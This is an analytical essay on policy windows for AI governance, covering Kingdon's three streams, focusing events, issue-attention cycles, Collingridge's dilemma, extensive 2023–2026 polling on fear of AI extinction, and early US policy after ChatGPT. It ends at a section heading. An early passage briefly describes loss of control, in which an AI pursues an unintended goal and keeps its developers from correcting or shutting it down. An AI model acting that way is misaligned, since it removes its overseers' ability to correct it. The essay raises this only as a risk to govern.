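# Windows of opportunity for AI governance as awareness of catastrophic risk spreads

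## Policy windows and catastrophic AI risk

A policy window is a limited period in which a government can adopt a measure that is normally out of reach. The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the idea in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which explains why governments take up some problems and not others. People who work on AI governance have since borrowed the idea because some of the measures they want are hard to adopt. Governments can usually manage disclosure duties and voluntary pledges in ordinary times, but binding rules that let a state test, block, license, slow or halt the development of powerful AI probably need a policy window. People disagree about whether such windows will open, how long they last, and whether growing reliance on AI will eventually put an end to them.

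### Catastrophic risk from AI

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death, very large economic destruction, permanent loss of human control or, at the extreme, human extinction. Most discussion concerns two routes to catastrophe, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person or a state uses an AI system to do harm they could not otherwise have done, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. In loss of control, an AI system causes harm nobody intended by pursuing a goal its developers did not mean to give it, and it is capable enough to keep them from correcting it or shutting it down. In 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, call this statement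 perhaps the most striking expression of concern about longer-term risks.

Some experts reject the more extreme claims, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the statement's signatories and has disagreed with them publicly. A common doubt is that loss of control would lead to extinction only after several steps, any of which could fail. A system would have to have a harmful goal, resist correction, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it and get hold of physical means. Misuse also takes several steps, since someone with instructions for a weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill. Other critics object that regulators would be guarding against hypothetical dangers. In response, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) cites harms that have already happened, such as the faked audio of a candidate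 that spread during Slovakia's 2023 elections. That is a fair argument for regulating AI, but a faked recording is hardly evidence about extinction. Some of the doubts also rested on the limits of 2023's AI systems, and those doubts are weaker now. The objection about the number of steps is harder to answer. It also matters politically whether or not it is right, because officials find it easier to put off a problem when experts disagree about it.

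### Kingdon's three streams

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes Kingdon's model of policymaking, in which three "streams" of activity run side by side, each at its own pace, and must meet before policy changes much. Kingdon proposed it in place of the textbook picture of government, in which a politician notices a problem, officials work out the possible solutions, and the politician picks the best one. He thought the textbook picture was wrong about the order of these events and about how closely they depend on one another.

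In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. Officials have time for only a fraction of them, and an issue's seriousness only partly explains how much attention it gets. A disaster can push an issue up the agenda, but Kingdon thought that a disaster may not hold attention for long unless it reinforces a worry people already had at the back of their minds.

In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups circulate proposals and amend one another's ideas, often for years. Kingdon called this the "policy primeval soup". The proposals that survive have usually gone through what he called softening. Specialists have to believe that a proposal would work and be comfortable with its values, its expected cost has to be tolerable, and there has to be a reasonable chance that the public and elected politicians will accept it.

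The politics stream gives policymakers the motive and opportunity to act. Sometimes sitting politicians change their minds because they sense a shift in the national mood or hear something new from parties and interest groups. Often, action requires a change of government or a shift in the balance of power in Congress.

When the streams meet, someone still has to attach a proposal they favour to a problem while politicians are willing to listen. Kingdon called such people "policy entrepreneurs". They can be legislators, officials, campaigners or anyone else with the necessary knowledge, persistence and luck.

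Suppose parents have complained for years about a road crossing outside a school. An engineer at the town hall already has a costed plan for a traffic light, which she drew up for a different junction. Then a car hits a child a few weeks before a close council election. A parent who has heard about the plan brings it to the next council meeting, and the council installs the light by summer. Without the plan, the council would probably have commissioned a study that arrived after the election.

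A proposal therefore generally has to exist before the window opens, because attention moves much faster than anyone can design a workable law. *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) quotes one of Kingdon's interviewees, who compared advocates to surfers who have to be ready to paddle when the big wave comes. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may only rise and stay high once policymakers know a solution is available. Most windows close before anyone has used them. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Brookings, 2026) lists a related failure among the costs of poor agenda management, where the window closes before the solutions have enough evidence behind them. A government that began drafting a licensing system for AI the day after a disaster would very likely have this problem.

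Softening is a particular problem for ambitious policy because the process that makes a proposal ready also tends to make it milder. The specialists in Kingdon's study often ended up with scaled-back versions of their original ideas because of cost. Advocates of strong AI rules may therefore have to choose between a strong text that few legislators are used to and a familiar one that no longer does much.

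One reason to be careful with the framework is that Kingdon built it to describe the US federal government, where power is divided and nobody controls the whole process. Cairney and Zahariadis think it looks like a good fit for the European Union for the same reason, but at first sight a worse one for Britain, where one party can dominate the legislature. A more basic complaint is that its terms are loose. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 journal articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022, and they acknowledge the criticism that researchers who share its vocabulary often define the terms differently. Loose terms can make the argument circular. If a "window" is whatever came before a law, then every law had one and the idea explains nothing. To avoid this, researchers need signs of a window that do not depend on the outcome,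 such as a jump in attention or a finished bill with a sponsor, and they need to examine cases where those signs appeared but no law followed.

### Events, attention and audiences

The best-known trigger for a window is what Kingdon called a focusing event. Kingdon used the term broadly, and Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, narrowed it in 1997. Birkland defined a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, and the harm is concentrated in a place or a community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at practically the same time. Birkland spoke of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand whether a particular event will substantially affect the political agenda, as Petridou, Sparf and colleagues explain in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*.

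When such an event does have an effect, it is largely because people can argue that government action would have prevented or reduced the harm, and newcomers to the debate can propose remedies. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated their field. Interest groups responded by trying to expand or contain the issue, so the same accident can mobilise both sides.

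How much policy changes after a disaster depends a good deal on the type of disaster. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, with its highly visible damage, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less effect on policy, partly because the harm was intangible and partly because nuclear politics was already polarised. An AI incident could easily be more like Three Mile Island than Exxon Valdez. Its damage might be spread thinly over many victims, or it might consist of something alarming that a system did inside a company's own computers, which the company would know about well before the public did. Such an incident could still be a warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible.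 The histories of nuclear power, CFCs and leaded petrol offer evidence on whether warning shots lead to policy.

Attention also fades, and the economist Anthony Downs thought it does so in a regular pattern. His *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. First, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public has little interest in it. Then comes "alarmed discovery", when the public also becomes confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, and by then another issue has usually arrived. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

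Downs expected only some problems to go through the issue-attention cycle. These problems share three features: most people do not suffer much from them, their causes bring real benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not intrinsically exciting, or no longer are. Catastrophic AI risk has the first two features in an extreme form, since nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe and a very large number of people and firms benefit from the technology. It does not obviously have the third, because new AI systems keep appearing and making news, which might hold attention for longer than Downs's theory predicts.

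His account is less gloomy than it sounds, because he also thought that the programmes and agencies created during the surge almost always persist. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) later tested this using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, among them defence and welfare, activity fell after the peak decade but was still on average 66 percent higher than before it. These figures count changes to organisations, not how strict their rules were, and an agency can outlive most of its powers. Still, the findings suggest that even a short window can have lasting effects.

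They also noticed that Downs did not make clear whether the public discovers the cost before or after the government acts. If the discovery comes afterwards, an agency with a budget, a staff and people who depend on it will already exist and will outlast the public's interest, whereas if it comes before, there may be nothing to preserve. For someone who wants a strong AI law, passing something during the surge of interest could therefore be more important than making the surge last.

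Kingdon, Birkland and Downs mostly discuss the attention of the public and of policymakers at large. The "risk awareness moment", an idea from 2023, is more specific about the audience. It is a point after which the people who matter for a given measure are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. A safety agreement between AI companies might need only the companies' leaders to be worried, while national regulation needs concern among people in particular parts of the government, and perhaps among voters too. A poll showing that the public is anxious about AI is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about the chances of a treaty.

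The concept leaves open what causes the concern, which could be an accident or a book, and whether opinion changes suddenly or gradually. It also allows that the moment may never come for some audiences, if AI advances faster than they change their minds. Even if it comes, awareness may not be enough. Officials may find that the measures take too long to put in place. They may learn about the benefits of AI along with the dangers and knowingly decide that the risk is worth taking. Or two governments may both want restraint but fail to agree on it because neither trusts the other to comply. In these last three cases, the problem stream in Kingdon's model is present but no effective policy follows, and better public information about the risk would not change that.

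### Collingridge's dilemma

The discussion so far has focused on attention and politics, but a government's ability to control a technology may also depend on how developed the technology is. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard argument for this in 1980, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, a technology can still be controlled, but too little is known about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

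The second half of the dilemma is entrenchment, the state in which so many people, firms and agencies rely on a technology that changing or restricting it is expensive and disruptive. Cars are a common example. A government that wanted to restrict them in 1900 would have faced opposition from a few enthusiasts, whereas today it would have to deal with suburbs, supply chains and commuters that depend on them. Carvão and colleagues connect the dilemma with what lawyers call the pacing problem, the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The two problems differ because a faster legislature would help with the pacing problem but would still have to act without knowing the harms.

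AI is an unusual fit for the early half of the dilemma. A technology's harms often take its users by surprise, but prominent AI developers were warning of the worst one before it had happened. Those warnings don't establish that enough is known to justify control, and sceptics dispute that it is. The later half may be harsher for AI than for the technologies Collingridge had in mind. His dilemma assumes that society can still correct a harm once it becomes obvious, however difficult that is. This might not be true of a catastrophe, so waiting for clear evidence carries a risk that it did not carry with traffic congestion, for example.

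Eguiluz and colleagues point out that Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as hopeless. He wanted decisions about technology to be "corrigible", meaning that people can find out they were wrong and change course at a bearable cost. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods, including keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment directly. He favoured many small units over a few very large ones with specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure, because small units leave more room to manoeuvre. The most advanced AI depends on huge data centres and looks much more like the type he warned about. However, a government can inspect and license a handful of large companies more easily than thousands of small ones, so the structure that makes AI expensive to abandon might also make it simpler to regulate for a time.

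### Four ways a window can close

Advocates who say that "the window is closing" can mean several different things, and it makes a practical difference which of them is true.

Attention may fade, as Downs described. This is the mildest case, because a new event can bring attention back and the proposals will still be there. Kingdon's metaphor comes from space flight, as Hudson notes in *Policy Windows*, where a mission that misses its launch window has to wait until the planets align again. The comparison is a little too comforting because political alignments don't recur on a timetable.

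A change in political control can close a policy window even when the danger and the public's view of it stay the same, because new officials bring different beliefs and allies. The US administration that took office in January 2025 revoked the previous government's main executive order on AI, issued in October 2023. Eguiluz and colleagues treat this as a turn towards deregulation, based on the premise that fewer rules would give the country a competitive advantage. Elections can open windows just as easily, and the next one can reverse such a change.

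Entrenchment may make action harder. Even when the public is worried and the government is sympathetic, a measure can still fail because too many people would lose too much by it. In the extreme case, entrenchment becomes lock-in, where a worse option persists because switching away from it is too expensive or disruptive. Economists have a formal model of this. Entrenchment probably affects some measures far more than others. A duty to test new AI models before release would have almost no effect on users of existing models, while an order to switch those models off could harm their users a great deal. Any claim that entrenchment has closed the window for AI policy as a whole therefore deserves suspicion.

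Finally, technical change may make a law ineffective even if the government is still able and willing to pass it. If anyone can download and run a dangerous model, for example, a licence requirement for its developer comes too late. Unlike a lost election, such a change may be permanent. It could also happen while concern is at its height. AI systems capable enough to frighten a government may be only slightly less capable than systems that could cause a catastrophe, which would leave little time to act.

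In practice the four overlap, and entrenchment is the hardest to detect. Firms that depend on AI lobby against restrictions and support sympathetic candidates, so entrenchment may show up as an ordinary political defeat. A bill can also fail because its sponsor lost interest in a year when AI use happened to be rising fast, and then the technology's spread explains nothing. Telling these situations apart requires the same information about each case:

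1. What raised concern, and among whom? An accident, a product launch and an open letter reach different audiences.
2. What did people propose, and did the proposal exist before the concern arose?
3. What did the government or the companies adopt? A binding power to stop a model and a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, can both make the news as "action on AI".
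4. What narrowed the window: fading attention, a change of political control, the cost of restricting something in wide use, or a technical change?
5. How entrenched was the technology by then? If entrenchment really closes windows, similar levels of concern should produce weaker measures as dependence on AI grows, and a strong measure adopted late, when reliance was already heavy, would count against the idea.

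## How worried the public and officials have become

Most Americans now say that AI worries them, and nearly three-quarters say they worry it could threaten human survival. Most also want companies to develop it more slowly. It is less clear how much of this is new. The polling firm YouGov has asked about extinction in the same words since 2023, and Americans were no more worried three years later, in the spring of 2026. At about that time, only 6 percent of voters counted AI among their two most important issues.

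### The polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38 percent of American adults were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, so misuse seems to trouble the public more than loss of control does. The poll was released on September 30, a few weeks after prominent people in the industry had publicly warned about the technology. Choi Won-jin (2026), of the Korean news site Newspim, reports that it sampled 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

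Quinnipiac also found that 86 percent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent were opposed. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted companies to slow down.

Other pollsters also found a preference for restraint, but by widely varying margins. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*, 55 percent thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the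 Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. The lowest figure came from Politico's September poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48 percent agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted them to continue because of the benefits.

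Much of this variation probably comes from the answers each poll offered. Politico's respondents could pick a pause or continued development but nothing in between, whereas Quinnipiac's could pick slowing down, which is a smaller commitment than a pause. The wish to slow down also predates the September warnings. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports on a 2023 poll of 1,001 Americans, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72 percent of voters preferred slower development and 8 percent preferred faster.

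The 86 percent support for safety standards is support for a principle. Respondents did not have to decide who would write the standards, what would happen to a company that failed them, or whether a federal rule should replace state ones. Opinion looks much less settled on specific questions. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens between March 31 and April 2, 75 percent wanted more regulation of AI, but respondents split over whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, with 31 percent in favour, 40 percent against and 30 percent unsure. A legislator who votes for a weak bill, or for one that removes stronger state rules, could therefore still claim public support.

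### "Concerned" is not the same as "likely"

People can reasonably say that extinction concerns them whether they put the chance at 2 percent or 60 percent. Questions about concern therefore produce high figures, but these are weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is.

Less than two weeks before Quinnipiac's poll, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults online, in a poll for Politico, how large the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it almost certain, 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate. The top two answers add up to 37 percent, about half of Quinnipiac's 73 percent.

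Polls get lower figures when they ask whether people think extinction is likely than when they ask whether people are concerned. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, and 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Source | Date of poll | What respondents said | Share |
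|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
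| Jain | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

These polls differ in method and timing as well as wording. Quinnipiac's interviewers telephone people at random, while YouGov surveys members of an online panel and offers "not sure" as an answer, which 18 percent chose. Two of the polls also came before the September warnings. Still, the wording probably affected the results, since Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival and YouGov asked whether it "will cause" the end of the human race.

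The answers of the 17 percent who said destruction is almost certain are hard to take literally, because a sixth of the population does not behave as though the world were about to end. Some of these respondents may have chosen the strongest answer available to express dislike of AI or the companies that make it.

Prompting also affects the results, since most Britons apparently agree that AI is a threat when a pollster raises it but few think of it on their own. One survey asked British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without suggesting any. About 9 percent named AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov asked about AI directly in December 2025, 75 percent of Britons were concerned that it could pose a threat to humanity.

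### What has changed since 2023

Quinnipiac's 73 percent is not directly comparable with its May 2023 poll, in which 54 percent of Americans said AI would threaten humanity, as reported in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). The earlier question contrasted threatening humanity with helping it, and 31 percent said AI would help. Someone who expected AI to help on balance but was still somewhat concerned about survival would be counted in the 31 percent in the earlier poll and the 73 percent in the later one, so the large apparent rise may partly reflect the change in question.

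YouGov's question is better for this purpose because its wording stayed the same. Each time, the firm asked people how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reports a fall to 36 percent in a survey that ran from late November to early December 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June. By the spring of 2026 the figure was 45 percent. The share who were very concerned was 18 percent, compared with 19 percent in 2023.

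Concern about extinction fell and then recovered. The smaller surveys have margins of error of about four points, which is enough to explain the one-point gap between 2023 and 2026 but probably not the ten-point drop in between. Earlier questions can also influence later answers, and the 2023 question came at the end of a three-question poll, while the 2026 one came near the end of a long survey about AI. Even so, the polls offer little evidence that awareness of catastrophic risk spread steadily from 2023 to early 2026. The pattern is closer to Downs's cycle of alarm, loss of interest and revival, although he wrote about attention and YouGov measured concern.

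YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, puts concern among liberals at 61 percent, up from 42 percent in 2023. Concern among conservatives was almost unchanged, at 44 percent compared with 45 percent in 2023.

Answers to repeated poll questions about AI in general have mostly become more negative, though some only slightly. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were worried about increased use of AI in June 2026, up from 68 percent in 2023. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50 percent a year earlier, a change too small to mean much.

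The change in Britain is similar. King's College London (2026) found that the share of British adults who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48 percent in October 2023 to 52 percent in June 2026. Office for National Statistics (2026) found that the share of people who disagree that AI will benefit them personally nearly doubled, from 14 percent in November 2023 to 27 percent in June 2026. The share who agree fell only from 38 to 36 percent, so most of the increase probably came from people who previously had no firm view. Neither question mentions catastrophe, and people may expect no benefit from AI because they have no use for it.

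The share of people who told Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose sharply in one year and then levelled off. In April 2025, 44 percent expected more harm and 38 percent more good. In Quinnipiac's March poll, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the figures were 55 and 34 percent. In September they were 53 and 34 percent, despite a summer of security incidents and then the industry's warnings. The question is a poor test of whether the warnings had an effect, because it asks about daily life, and a person newly afraid of extinction in ten years' time could easily give the same answer as before. Over those six months, opposition to having a data centre built nearby rose from 65 to 72 percent, according to Choi.

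### Concern without salience

The numbers are far smaller for salience, which is how much an issue weighs in people's votes and in politicians' use of time. In the poll that Jain describes, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity, but just 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

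If 27 percent thought extinction likely and 25 percent thought so without ranking AI highly, only about 2 percent thought extinction likely and also ranked AI highly. That would mean that around two-thirds of the voters for whom AI was a top issue did not think it likely to cause extinction. They may have been thinking about jobs, electricity bills or their children's schooling. Rounding makes such small figures unreliable, but they are a reason not to assume that every politically active opponent of AI supports rules against catastrophe.

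The mismatch may arise because people doubt that politicians can do anything about the risk, or think it is too distant to matter in the next election. They may also have hardly thought about extinction before answering the pollster. A top-two ranking is a demanding test too, since most voters care about more than two issues, and the poll came before the September warnings. By then, The Straits Times reports, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That suggests attention had grown, but people can follow a story without basing their vote on it.

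Asking people whether an issue is important can overstate its salience. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said so about promoting innovation. Respondents could call all of these important because they didn't have to choose among them, as politicians with limited legislative time do.

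Chapman University in California runs a survey of Americans' fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI fears entered the top ten for the first time, in data from the spring. Fear of AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh. Both ranked above climate change, but they concern elections and the economy rather than catastrophic risk. Fear of corrupt officials also comes first every year, and it has forced few governments to act.

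There is some evidence that worry has affected what people do. In a September Opinium poll, reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Cutting back seems to take more effort than expressing worry in a survey, though the poll relied on people's own accounts of what they did. The warnings may also have had less effect than the poll suggests. In June, King's College London had found that 42 percent of British adults were deliberately limiting their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security, and some of them may have cited the warnings in September as a new reason for what they were already doing.

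### Party, age and use of AI

In 2023 American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI ending humanity, but three years later the gap was 17 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar division in September, when 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. Polarisation makes an issue harder to legislate on, as happened with nuclear power after Three Mile Island. If all the new concern is in one party, it does little to help pass a law that needs votes from both.

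The parties are less divided than those figures suggest, however, because they differ more in how concerned they are than in whether they are concerned. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Adding the somewhat concerned brings the totals to 89 and 78 percent. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the Politico poll by 2024 vote. The same share of Harris and Trump voters, 17 percent, thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. Among Trump voters, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted development to continue. If a Republican legislator voted for restraint, at least as many of the party's voters would therefore support that position as oppose it, even if the president did not share it.

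Whether younger or older Americans seem more worried about AI depends on the question. The AP-NORC poll found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Quinnipiac found that adults born from 1997 to 2008 were the most likely to expect job losses, at 81 percent. But when YouGov asked people in the spring to pick words for how they felt about advances in AI, 39 percent of those under 30 chose "concerned", against 53 percent of those 65 and over, and the young were much more likely to choose "excited". Young Americans may be both more enthusiastic about the technology and more worried about their own careers. Their enthusiasm may be fading, since Gallup (2026) reports that after two years of improvement, Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened this year, especially among young adults.

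Chapman found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51 percent of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26 percent of all adults. According to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, daily users are also the only group in Britain in which more people view AI companies favourably than unfavourably, and 76 percent of non-users view them unfavourably.

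If using AI reassures people, its spread would gradually weaken public support for restrictions, which is one way entrenchment could close a policy window. But these surveys compare different people at one moment, and optimists may be more willing to use AI. Pessimism has also grown as use has spread. Between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points.

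Knowledge of AI is not associated with concern in the same way that use is. In the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent overall. Quinnipiac's March poll had a similar result for concern about AI in general. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so those who claimed to know the most may mostly be people who follow the news closely. It still seems wrong to assume that fear of AI comes mainly from unfamiliarity with it.

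### Britain and the United States

Public concern about extinction also rose in Britain in 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence...* (2023) describes the rise as sudden after six years of tracking. But YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that even in the week when the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety, only 18 percent of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50 percent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society.

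In December 2025, YouGov found that 75 percent of Britons were concerned that AI "could pose a threat to humanity." A few months later, 45 percent of Americans were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. The difference in wording probably accounts for much of this gap, because a threat to humanity covers many outcomes short of extinction. When Quinnipiac asked Americans a similarly broad question, the figure was almost the same as YouGov's for Britons.

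Polls on what people want done are also hard to compare. Opinium found in September that 37 percent of British adults would pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards are in place and that 18 percent would stop it altogether. The combined 55 percent is somewhat above the 48 percent of Americans who chose a pause in Politico's poll, but British respondents could choose between two kinds of halt. Large parts of both publics seem to favour strong restrictions in principle. Without identical questions, the polls cannot establish which public is more worried.

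### What officials know

Officials' awareness is harder to measure than the public's. Politicians choose their public words for effect, and a politician who mentions AI in a speech may be talking about chips or homework. Counting such mentions would measure interest in the technology more than concern about catastrophe.

Public statements show that some leaders have come across the argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, took the danger seriously enough to propose banning the development of artificial superintelligence, while President Trump dismissed warnings about existential risk. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that international cooperation on AI would be central to his country's G20 presidency, a promise compatible with almost any view of the risk.

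Some AI safety advocates think such leaders are exceptions. According to an estimate that circulated among them in July 2026, most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and this was the main reason they were not worried. If so, the public could be much more worried than the people who write the rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, similarly thought the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll showed a divergence between elite and popular opinion.

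The estimate is weakly supported, though. It is the judgement of one advocate, who runs an organisation that briefs policymakers and openly acknowledged the conflict of interest. Two counts accompany it. Out of 1,534 written submissions to a UN dialogue on AI, one mentioned "takeover" and fewer than 1 percent explicitly mentioned existential risks. But civil-society organisations wrote those submissions, and officials may know more or less than they do. Industry also had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did, but that count measures access and doesn't show what anyone discussed. Clark's remark has similarly indirect support, since the poll he was commenting on had asked only voters.

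Surveys of experts help to show what officials would hear if they asked, but they cannot fill this gap. TechTarget describes a study led by MIT in which 272 AI experts from 37 countries assessed 24 categories of risk over five years. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and see anonymised feedback in between. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent for 18 of the categories. Catastrophic outcomes included economic losses of more than $100 billion, which a single very destructive hurricane can cause, so an official who heard only the percentage might think the experts meant something worse, such as extinction.

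The same article argues that governments act fastest on risks that fit their existing security institutions, citing a US executive order on early access to AI models that followed a cybersecurity scare. This would explain how officials could worry about hacking but give little thought to loss of control. It also suggests a different obstacle from the one the advocates describe. Briefings could widen the policy window considerably if officials have never heard the case for catastrophic risk. But if they have already decided that hacking or competition with China matters more, further briefings may change few minds, and advocates would need new evidence or different officials.

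## Washington from ChatGPT to the repeal of Biden's AI order

The first federal policy window for AI opened without an accident. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, in November 2022. Less than six months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to license companies like his own. Congress never required licenses. Instead, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, made voluntary commitments in July 2023. That October, President Biden issued an order requiring them to report to the government, which his successor revoked less than fifteen months later.

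ChatGPT only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Its release was sudden, and politicians learned about it at roughly the same time as everyone else, but no disaster had happened. Fortune (2023) describes concern starting with teachers, who feared that pupils would cheat on their homework, and spreading to falsehoods, copyright and jobs. At a hearing in May 2023, several senators said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake. Kingdon thought events hold attention better when they reinforce an existing worry, as ChatGPT did. Because of that worry, many senators also approached AI as the successor to social media, and asked more about faked election information and privacy than about catastrophe.

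### Two open letters

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. Its longer-term demands included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and liability for harm.

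More than 30,000 people signed, among them the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the labs did not pause. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected them to. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute claimed other results, citing the congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and stronger draft of the EU's AI law that followed the letter. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, given how much attention ChatGPT was getting.

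The letter also called for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify it (Fortune, 2023). The institute did not publish its policy recommendations until April 12, three weeks later, so a government that wanted to impose a moratorium in March would have had to design one itself.

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released the second letter, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. None of those three chief executives is among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute listed for the pause letter. This is not surprising, since the pause would have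 stopped their work, while the statement proposed no particular measure. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement's organisers wanted to "open up discussion" because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. By that standard it succeeded, but it also left each signatory free to decide later which rules, if any, the risk justified.

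### The Senate hearing and what followed

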